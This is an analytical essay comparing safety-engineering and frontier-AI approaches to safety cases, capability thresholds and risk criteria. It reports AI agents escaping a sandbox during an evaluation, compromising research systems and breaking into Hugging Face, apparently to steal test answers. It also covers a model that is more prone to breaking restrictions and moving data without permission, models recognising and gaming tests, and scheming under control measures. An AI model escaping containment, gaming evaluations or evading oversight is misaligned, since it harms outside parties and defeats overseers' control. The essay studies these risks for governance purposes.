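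*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a broader proposal from York, arranges several arguments in layers within one safety case. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top argument is ethical and covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it is an argument about the whole system in its setting, and below that is an argument for each AI model in the system, whether general-purpose or built for a single task. Frontier safety cases would belong at this model level.

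One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network. The hazards are that emergency services miss a fire or go to one that does not exist. The engineers derive requirements from these hazards. The service must place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, report it within three hours of its start and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. False alarms may not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. The engineers then work out what the network must achieve for the whole service to meet these figures.

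Habli and colleagues call the frontier work "significant and essential", but say that researchers do it without a specific deployment in mind. Even a capability threshold for biological weapons assumes a setting, they argue, because the model can do harm only if someone has the intent and the materials. They also concede that the use of safety cases in regulation lacks robust evidence, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. An official review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise, which is a difficulty for those, including AI Now, who ask AI developers to adopt the practice.

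### From safe AI to the safe use of AI

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, has written papers with Khlaaf on the assurance of machine learning. He and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, have developed a different answer from AI Now's. Their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), partly funded by the US military, starts from the rule that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning.

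Safety-critical systems have to be so reliable that testing cannot make up for the lack of understanding. An airliner's critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Demonstrating the airliner's failure rate by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

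Aircraft makers avoid this because they understand their designs. If that understanding makes them 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, a failure-free test supports confidence that the system will run without failure for about ten times as long as the test. The aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in the first year, when few are in service, and 10,000 hours of tests would support confidence in that period. The first year's experience then supports confidence in the next. The developer of an opaque model may have no such initial confidence.

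Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety to depend on guards, separate components that check what the AI does as it runs and override it when necessary. This works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and turn it back, however badly the AI flies.

A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to detect other road users, and detecting them well requires AI. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software could have failed in the same way.

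Using two differently built systems helps, but engineers can't easily tell how much. As with the chemical plant's relief valve and shutdown, they can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent, and a scene that makes one system fail may well make the other fail too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use diversity as one layer of defence in depth. In their preferred design, one AI drives, a differently built AI watches for danger, and a simple, conventionally engineered emergency system backs up both. Assurance comes from the emergency system, so the second AI only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

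*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a short position paper published the following year (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), places systems on a continuum according to how much of each system is AI. At one end are systems such as self-driving cars, which use AI for perception and conventional engineering for much of the rest. Engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and build guards around it. Next come systems built for a single purpose that AI makes possible, such as logistics. Because the purpose is known, engineers can still identify the hazards, calculate how dependable the system must be and design its protections accordingly.

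Some products are little more than a wrapper around a large language model. The model's general failings then add to the hazards of the application, and developers tend to put the protections inside the model, through more training or careful instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that these protections will always be imperfect because the model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare. They want a check outside the model, which will often need AI too, though conventional software is sometimes enough. For example, when a model translates a plain-English specification into a formal language, a verification tool can find errors and send them back to the model until the translation passes.

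Guards are weakest for a general model that can operate a computer and do almost any office task. Nobody can fully specify a correct result in advance, and the system can also cause harm by doing exactly what a malicious user asks, such as finding software flaws to attack. If a user asks for help rewriting an essay, a guard cannot reliably distinguish a student who is plagiarising from one who is improving their English. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby admitted that guards and internal monitors "may prove inadequate" for advanced general-purpose systems.

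The 2025 paper describes aligning opaque models as an intractable problem and calls for engineers to stop trying and work on using AI safely instead. Its reasons support a narrower conclusion, that nobody can yet show to a safety engineer's standard that such a model is aligned. Alignment training could still make dangerous behaviour rarer and so reduce the demands on the guards. Bloomfield and Rushby value the second AI in their car for that reason, and they accept that improvements inside the model are "welcome and necessary".

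The engineers' case is weakest on the gravest threats. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby called existential threats from AI remote, on the grounds that current technology was a long way from "real intelligence", and described the attention to such threats as a distraction amounting to regulatory capture. Yet in 2024 they had conceded that human-level general AI might arrive soon. They also thought it infeasible to guard such a system, so people would have to ensure that its goals matched their own. If nobody can do that, their approach depends on such a system remaining a distant prospect.

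Planning mainly for systems "only a little more powerful" than those of 2025 has become a poor bet, because within a year of the position paper, the Hugging Face break-in occurred and Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. These events do not prove that a takeover is near, but Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that an existential threat requires massive assurance even at low probability. Their advice on outside checks is useful whether or not the forecast proves right.

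### Safety as a property of people and machines together

Roel Dobbe, one of the AI Now Institute's first postdoctoral researchers, wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) in response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a few days earlier. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline Nancy Leveson helped found, in which engineers analyse machines, operators, managers, work procedures and regulation as one system.

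The experts' report defined a system as one or more AI models together with components such as user interfaces and content filters. It defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this definition of a system leaves out the users and everyone else involved. An analyst who uses it will look for better filters and may overlook a training requirement for staff, a change in working procedures or a ban.

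Much of the brief distinguishes safety from reliability. A reliable component can still contribute to harm, and Dobbe gives the example of accurate facial recognition used to persecute a group. A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying can still be safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Responsibility also depends on the whole system. Once developers know how their product fails in use, the resulting harm is foreseeable, and Dobbe thinks they should not leave ordinary users to catch the failures.

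General-purpose models suffer from what system-safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. Software has no equivalent of the material strength that limits what a bridge designer can attempt, so designers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands the result. When companies build products on someone else's model, the programmers are also far from the people who know the hospital or power grid where it will run. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that something simpler may be better for many safety-critical settings.

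The weather example counts against such a sweeping conclusion. If an airline can operate safely with unreliable forecasts, a hospital could in principle operate safely with an unreliable general-purpose model, as long as the rest of the system caught the model's errors. Finding out whether it could in practice would require a hazard analysis of that hospital, and Dobbe does not offer one for any particular system. Testing the model is still useful even though context matters, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous almost anywhere the public can use it.

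Dobbe's wide boundary also has a drawback. The brief connects AI safety with climate change, inequality and threats to democracy. These may all be real harms, but an engineer needs to know when an analysis is complete and who must act on it, and both are harder to determine in a wider system. Dobbe wrote the brief quickly, before a summit in Paris, and describes it as a prompt for discussion rather than a complete account.

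### What each would keep, change and discard

| | Keep | Change | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feakins and colleagues | Safety cases for frontier models, with capability tests as part of the evidence | Argue from before training until retirement; keep hazard logs; explain how evidence supports each claim | Release decisions that rest only on tests of the finished model; risk cases |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Rigorous assurance cases; better training as a useful extra | Put effort into outside checks, diversity and layered protection; regulate the deployed system | Alignment as the basis for assurance; the policy focus on existential risk |
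| Dobbe | Technical protections as one part of a wider design | Analyse people, organisations and technology together; derive the model's requirements from the system | The idea that a model can be safe by itself; general-purpose models in many safety-critical settings |

Dobbe's position is the closest to AI Now's, since both would keep general-purpose models out of many critical functions. But AI Now's argument depends heavily on numerical risk thresholds, while Dobbe says little about how much risk is acceptable and much more about who is included in the analysis.

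The York researchers are more willing to work with what developers already have. Feakins and colleagues suggest that Google's critical capability levels and the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic was using at the time could serve as counterparts to safety integrity levels if industry standards were developed to support them. AI Now would reject the comparison, and rightly, because a capability level contains no failure rate. The York group also disagrees with AI Now about where general-purpose models may be used. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) note that such models are already entering safety-critical systems, including clinical assistants. They accept that the models' complexity can exceed the bounds of established methods, and propose extending those methods with the BIG argument.

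Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an untrusted model in a critical system if a well-assured guard could contain its failures. That would permit its use in a drone confined to a fixed block of airspace, which AI Now would refuse. Nobody knows how to build such a guard for an open-ended military assistant, so in that case they would have little reason to disagree with AI Now. The two sides differ more sharply over who should do the checking. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby thought the only feasible way to anticipate AI's disruptions was scrutiny inside the companies that build it, voluntary or compulsory, combined with public disclosure and debate. Their precedent was American aviation, where some of the manufacturers' own engineers act for the regulator because they know the product best. They acknowledged that the Boeing 737 MAX scandal had exposed the danger of regulatory capture, but thought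 the arrangement had otherwise worked well.

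## The frontier safety researchers' case for starting from capabilities

Safety engineers begin with a particular use and work out what a system must achieve to be safe in it, whereas frontier safety researchers begin with what a model can do, because the harms they most want to prevent are very large and could come from almost any use. The main papers making the researchers' case date from 2024 and early 2025, before AI Now's critique and the York paper on frontier safety cases, so they do not reply to either. Where their arguments bear on the critics' objections, this section reconstructs a reply, but the researchers made those arguments for other purposes.

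### Why the capability comes before the use

Functional safety standards deal mainly with equipment that fails. A stuck valve can endanger a chemical plant, and engineers can estimate how often valves stick. But a model that explains to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen has worked as built, since its developers wanted it to answer technical questions well. Khlaaf and Myers West of AI Now agree that a system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe, but the two sides differ over method. In a hazard and operability study, engineers look for departures from the intended flow or temperature. The model is dangerous when it behaves as intended, and whether it does harm depends on who is asking.

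*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats widespread, open-ended use as normal and calls it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually. A capability test can cover every setting at once, whereas a hazard analysis covers only one. If a developer can show that a model is unable to guide anyone through making a pathogen, even with every restriction removed, then it cannot do so in a school, a hospital or a terrorist's flat, and the developer does not have to list those places. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument.

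An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability covers only harms that require that ability. A model with no alarming abilities can still kill a patient by misreading a scan. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges this, listing system failure in high-risk settings among the dangers that may need separate arguments and giving medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a safety case might exclude. A defender could therefore answer AI Now by agreeing that a frontier safety case does not make a model fit for a hospital or a weapons system. This reply is good, but it depends on someone enforcing the exclusion. The paper notes that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses.

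Clymer and colleagues set out the steps of an inability argument in more detail than most frontier safety frameworks do:

1. A red team lists the strategies by which users, or the AI itself, could cause a catastrophe.
2. It designs safe "proxy tasks" that the model would have to manage if it could carry out those strategies. For a model that might survive on the internet by earning money, one such task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.
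3. Developers train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails.
4. They argue that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. They argue that the model will not gain the ability while it is in service.
6. They argue that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might attack.

AI Now objects that a score on a biology test doesn't identify a user or an accident. Here the test comes from a scenario, so the objection applies only to tests that developers run without one. The last three steps are the weak points. Clymer and colleagues say that it is not well understood when this kind of training reveals a hidden ability, and that an advanced model might resist it. They recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing the model on easier versions of each task. A model that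 can do only the easier versions would still have to improve before it became dangerous. The governance paper sketches an expiry rule based on the same idea, under which the safety case lapses once the model has gained more than a year's expected improvement from better prompting and software tools, or once someone has trained it further with over 10% of the computing power originally used.

There is also no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate a failure rate. As an illustration, the governance paper defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experience could never confirm that a model meets such a limit. A thousand models running for a century without incident would supply 100,000 model-years, only 1% of the ten million in which one such event would be expected at that rate. The paper therefore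 allows early safety cases to use capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds, but under its proposal, later cases would measure risk directly. Nuclear engineers also had few large accidents to count, so they estimated the probability of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

Attackers make such figures harder to use even where they exist. Suppose one prompt in ten million draws a dangerous answer from a model. A test with 100,000 random prompts would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive about 100 of them daily, and an attacker who discovered the right wording would use it every time and could share it. A valve's failure rate is easier to use because heat and corrosion do not adapt to exploit its weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues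 warn that a developer's testers may put less effort into breaking a model's safeguards than its users do collectively. An inability argument is attractive partly because it does not rely on those safeguards.

The critics can fairly reply that security engineers have dealt with adaptive attackers for decades, and Khlaaf has worked among them. Even against such attackers, these engineers study a particular network, its defenders and what it protects. So although the presence of an adversary is a reason to doubt that a failure rate measured in ordinary use will hold under attack, it doesn't justify skipping the analysis of a particular system.

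### Provisional cases and what they leave out

Despite these difficulties, frontier safety researchers think it would be a mistake to wait until the methods are mature, because companies will release models in the meantime. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe the risks as new, fast-changing and hard to pin down. In 2024, Geoffrey Irving made AISI's case for starting early. Irving thought full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible, but proposed writing detailed sketches so that other researchers could find the holes. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, argue that safety cases can help developers keep their Seoul commitments, and list open questions about how to write such cases.

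Developers make a similar argument about regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow, so that the perfect does not become "the enemy of good". OpenAI has also asked the US Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on capabilities.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues for safety cases over detailed rules because rules go out of date quickly, developers know more than regulators do, and the few companies at the frontier have the resources for the extra work. It admits that reviewers might pass a poor case, since their judgement is subjective, and that a regulator could come to depend on the industry for its knowledge. The paper says developers should start writing safety cases now, because that is how the methods will improve, but decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods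 are more robust. It also says that a sufficiently advanced system should not be deployed if nobody can make an adequate safety case for it.

That last rule is close to AI Now's own, that a system which cannot meet the standard should stay out of critical work. The main difference is that AI Now applies it to today's models in safety-critical and military settings, while the governance paper applies it to future models with much more dangerous abilities. The argument for provisional methods therefore supports practising on current models, but gives much less support to a company that approves a dangerous model on the strength of a provisional case.

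The governance paper also answers part of York's complaint that frontier safety cases start too late. It recommends sketching the argument during development, using it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and updating it after release. York's criticism fits the worked examples better than it fits this advice. The two sides are also closer on safety culture than York suggests. AISI called its template for current systems a proof of concept and said that a full case might also have to argue that the organisation's safety culture was appropriate and its staff properly trained.

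The frontier work takes a good deal from established practice, and its authors are open about most of what they omit.

| Source | Borrowed | Knowingly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Division into subsystems, modelled on failure modes and effects analysis; Goal Structuring Notation; aviation's matrix of severity and probability | Harms short of catastrophe, such as bias |
| *Safety cases for frontier AI* | A stated scope, objective, argument and evidence; upper and lower risk limits with an ALARP region between them | A single defined use; numerical limits in early cases |
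| AISI | The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case; deliberate searches for evidence against safety | Full cases for much more capable models |
| OpenAI | Structured evidence before training continues; investigation of incidents | The rigour of aviation and nuclear power |

OpenAI borrows the least from safety engineering. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI. It has no equivalent of the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, so a developer could follow it without specifying how reliably a safeguard must work.

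### After the inability argument

The frontier safety researchers all expected inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, to stop working as models became more capable. AISI held in 2024 that capability evaluations were enough because existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks. Clymer and colleagues rated such tests strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on how far they extend to more powerful systems. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

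They describe three arguments to use after inability: control, trustworthiness and deference. They compare all four with explanations of why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail, as a capable model might be monitored and confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software). In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free but does not steal. In a deference argument, people accept the word of a security chief, a role that a credible AI adviser would play. The paper rates sixteen arguments, and none gets full marks for all three of practicality, strength and reach.

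OpenAI passed this point for cyberattacks in September 2026, when it judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody can make an inability argument for such a model, so OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Its 2026 documents reflect this change. In September it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It attributed the gap in rigour to the new complexity that emerges at each level of capability.

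In November, OpenAI divided its safeguards by stage. During research it confines models to sandboxes, during internal use it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour, and after release it also guards against misuse. Training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, most of these safeguards are forms of control, and some concern trustworthiness. The 2024 papers had warned that arguments from control and trustworthiness lacked well-established methods and had never been tested in practice. OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases, at the stage for which the field was least ready.

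Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped to develop the control approach, doubts that safety cases will do much good. In early 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if companies built AI better than the top human experts within four years, they would have less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case for it. Such a case would be a thorough, checkable argument that the chance of an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

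Much of the difficulty comes from scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15% chance that the evidence would bring the probability of scheming down to around 3%. Even then, the developer would need to cut the risk another twelvefold to reach 0.25%. The developer would also need to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments' spies, which Greenblatt expected no company to manage in that time.

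Greenblatt also expects a company that cannot make a safety case to continue anyway, because a pause of several years would leave it unable to compete. In many circumstances, Greenblatt would not want a relatively careful company to pause, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. On this view, a test is of little use if a bad result would not change anyone's plans. Greenblatt prefers plain risk analysis and worries that writing a safety case makes researchers advocates for a model's safety.

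Clymer and colleagues propose to counter the advocacy with the "risk case" to which York objects. An independent team would write it, so that regulators in effect put the model on trial. They offer no comparable remedy for a company that ignores the verdict, and York's better arguments would not help with that either if the decision remains with the company. The probabilities are Greenblatt's own judgements, and others in the field may estimate them differently, but the point about incentives does not depend on them. That point gives both critics and defenders a reason to want someone outside the company to have the power to refuse.

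### The Hugging Face break-in

AI Now and other critics writing in 2025 could treat the dangerous capabilities in frontier safety frameworks as largely speculative, but as of 2026 that premise no longer holds for cyberattacks.

In the summer, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents (models that act through software tools) can turn security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability. The agents got out of their sandbox, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and in July broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In an early account, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) wrote that the model was trying to steal the test's answers.

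Khlaaf attributes the break-in to a badly specified task and an insecure sandbox, and several facts support this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping the sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar lessons from the incident, such as isolating anything that executes code and monitoring credentials. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques.

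Others see the break-in as an early loss of control. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that better containment may fix the immediate leak but will fail in the long term, because the models are showing the misalignment that safety researchers feared. ZURB, a design company, summarises his view and adds that OpenAI, in its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, found it more likely than its predecessor to break restrictions, take destructive actions and move data without permission. OpenAI also groups the break-in with "other misaligned model activity".

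The two readings are compatible. In a fault tree, the attack would require both the hole in the sandbox and the agents' readiness to go through it, so removing either would have prevented it. Khlaaf is right that a secure sandbox would have been enough on this occasion. But engineers do not usually have to contain a component that searches for a way out, and a sandbox that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for a more skilled successor.

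Clear instructions to stay inside should have kept the agents there if the problem was a badly specified task, but some would have left anyway if the models were misaligned. Nobody has published a rerun with better instructions, which would be the obvious test. The finding about GPT-5.6 Sol gives some reason to doubt that wording alone would have been enough. The two explanations may also partly describe the same problem, since a system that pursues its score at the expense of what its developers wanted is a standard example of misalignment. The incident still fell well short of the irreversible loss of human control that concerned AISI in 2024. In Willison's account, the model was trying to cheat on a test, which is far from seeking lasting power.

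Both readings assume that the models could break into a real company without human help. The Critical rating that OpenAI later gave Astra supports that assumption and shows an ability that a developer has to plan for. But because the rating is OpenAI's own and assumes the right tools and access, it does not show how often Astra would succeed against a company that was actively defending itself. Evidence about biological weapons must come from other tests.

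The defenders can fairly claim that capability evaluations detected this change. OpenAI identified Astra as a possible Critical model before releasing it, and confirmed the rating after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and the company strengthened its safeguards in response.

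The break-in supports capability thresholds much less. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical level. As of July, OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level, so the agents that did the damage were below the threshold. They did it during a capability evaluation with a fixed task, a known network and identifiable operators, the conditions in which ordinary hazard analysis works best. An engineer who asked what would happen if the agents reached the internet would probably have called for a training environment with no live connection and a quick way to stop the run, both of which OpenAI has since adopted.

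## Whether capability evaluations can replace hazard analysis and risk acceptance criteria

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a capability evaluation. Khlaaf and Myers West object that capability evaluations show only what a model can do. They don't identify how a system in use could cause harm, which is the purpose of hazard analysis, or set how much risk is too much, which is the purpose of a risk acceptance criterion. Developers' closest equivalent to such a criterion is the capability threshold, and the dispute is about whether a threshold based on ability can replace one based on harm.

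### From a tolerable death rate to a test

Suppose a chemical plant has a gas detector that automatically shuts off a leaking line. The plant needs this protection about once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and if the detector fails then, the chance that someone dies is 0.2. Without a working detector there would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 deaths a year. If the tolerable rate for this hazard is 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, the detector may fail at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the times it is needed, or one in 2,000, which falls in SIL 3.

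The owner then has to show that the detector fails no more than once in 2,000 demands. A detector with exactly that failure rate has a probability of (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ of getting through n trials without a failure. This falls to 5% at about 6,000 trials, so 6,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than the target. If the detector failed once, about 9,500 trials would be needed. Waiting for 6,000 real leaks would take 12,000 years, so engineers combine a smaller number of tests with the known failure rates of the parts and an analysis of the design. The trials also have to be representative, because testing with 6,000 small leaks in still air would show little about how the detector handles a large leak in a high wind.

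OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, from the April 2025 version of its framework, makes a useful comparison.

| Step | Gas detector | OpenAI's "High" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm | Someone dies in a gas leak | A novice creates a known biological or chemical threat; severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
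| Estimate how often the protection is needed | Once every two years | No figure for how many people will try |
| Estimate how often a failure leads to the harm | One time in five | No figure |
| Set the tolerable rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year | None |
| Derive the required reliability | At most one failure in 2,000 demands | Safeguards before release, with no maximum failure rate |
| Show that the protection meets it | About 6,000 clean trials, or fewer trials plus analysis | Evaluations of the model and tests of the safeguards, with no target rate to compare them with |

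The first and last steps have rough counterparts in OpenAI's framework, but the four in between have no figures. Without those figures, nobody can work out whether a safeguard is good enough. If a filter stops 99% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon, ten attempts a year would lead to one success every ten years, while 10,000 would lead to 100 a year.

A model that gives attackers no help adds nothing to the risk, however many attackers there are. An inability argument, which claims that a model can't give such help, can therefore replace all the missing figures. While that argument held, developers had a fair reason to skip the rest of the risk calculation.

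In biology, evaluations no longer clearly establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that its GPT-5 model met the High threshold but treated it as if it had. That was cautious, but the evaluations had not settled whether the model met the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its threshold for known weapons. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy was then in force, and the current version still has a threshold for known weapons.

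### The evaluation gap

The inability argument also depends on the evaluation finding a dangerous ability if the model has one. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in use the evaluation gap.

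A gas detector works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so 6,000 trials are evidence of how it will respond to the next real leak. If an AI model can recognise a test, the trials no longer represent how it behaves in use, and running more of them does not help.

Misleading capability tests can also affect hazard analysis, because it needs the same information about what the model can do. But an engineer would treat a misleading test as a possible failure and ask what would limit the resulting damage. A framework in which a test result alone triggers the safeguards has no backup if that result is wrong.

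### What twelve frameworks leave out

The gaps in OpenAI's threshold are typical. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion.

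| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

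Risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes acceptance criteria, has the lowest combined score. A company could greatly improve its governance by copying its peers, but there is much less to copy for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing.

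Several of the weakest items match the empty rows in the gas detector comparison. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. None fully justified its claim that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, although Google DeepMind got half marks for linking its security levels to specific threats.

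The companies also scored between 0% and 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance. Finding such risks is a large part of what hazard analysis is for. The guide words in a hazard and operability study make a team consider deviations it would not otherwise have thought of, whereas most AI safety frameworks start from a fixed list of two to four risk areas.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a brief policy could score badly. The scoring criteria come from an earlier proposal that one of the study's authors co-wrote, so a low score partly reflects how far a framework departs from that proposal. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding about acceptance criteria,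 which anyone can check by looking for a number in the frameworks.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), a group led from Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a literature review covering five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They sorted the problems they found into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict between AI practice and established risk management, and a failure to carry out what is already agreed. They deliberately offered no solutions.

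Their classification is helpful here because the two sides would classify the missing criterion differently. AI Now treats its absence mainly as a conflict with established practice, which developers could resolve by adopting that practice. But if the obstacle is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, a developer could publish a criterion and still be unable to show that its model met it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also identifies a problem with "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some chosen baseline. Established safety standards address the total risk that remains after protection, whereas developers increasingly assess marginal risk, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. For example, if each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over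 the previous one, total risk would rise by 63%. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2021. However, a clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to judge its safeguards against what competitors do, which can change over time.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) offer the most careful defence of capability thresholds, but they concede a good deal to the critics. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they call risk thresholds "more principled" because they concern harm directly. They still count a capability threshold as a kind of risk acceptance criterion, since it sets a condition under which a risky activity may go ahead. Khlaaf and Myers West would reject that label, but the paper's proposal partly meets their objections.

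Under the proposal, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for decisions about particular models. American nuclear regulators also use their safety goals indirectly, to judge whether power plants in general need new requirements.

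The approach is indirect because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. Past incidents are scarce, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A strict limit on estimated risk would also give a company a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no one person can steer the total.

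A weakness of this defence is that an estimate too poor to decide a release is also a poor basis for setting a capability threshold. The uncertainty remains when a company builds it into a threshold, and it may become harder to see. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this, since they want risk thresholds to inform both kinds of decision without determining either. Their method would still be an improvement, because outsiders could see and challenge the assumptions behind a threshold.

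In practice, developers have followed the second half of the advice much more than the first. They rely on capability thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that companies had set them ad hoc and with limited justification. Such thresholds can produce inconsistent results. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts but reached no threshold in Anthropic's policy, which had none for cyberattacks and still doesn't. A common limit on risk would at least have required both companies to assess whether their models exceeded it.

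AI Now's alternative is to hold AI to established risk thresholds, but other industries do not agree on one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances allow a probability of one in a million, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels prohibit even one in a billion. Someone would still have to choose a threshold for AI, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

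### Attempts to calculate the risk

Since late 2025, several groups have tried to fill in the missing figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, sets out six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
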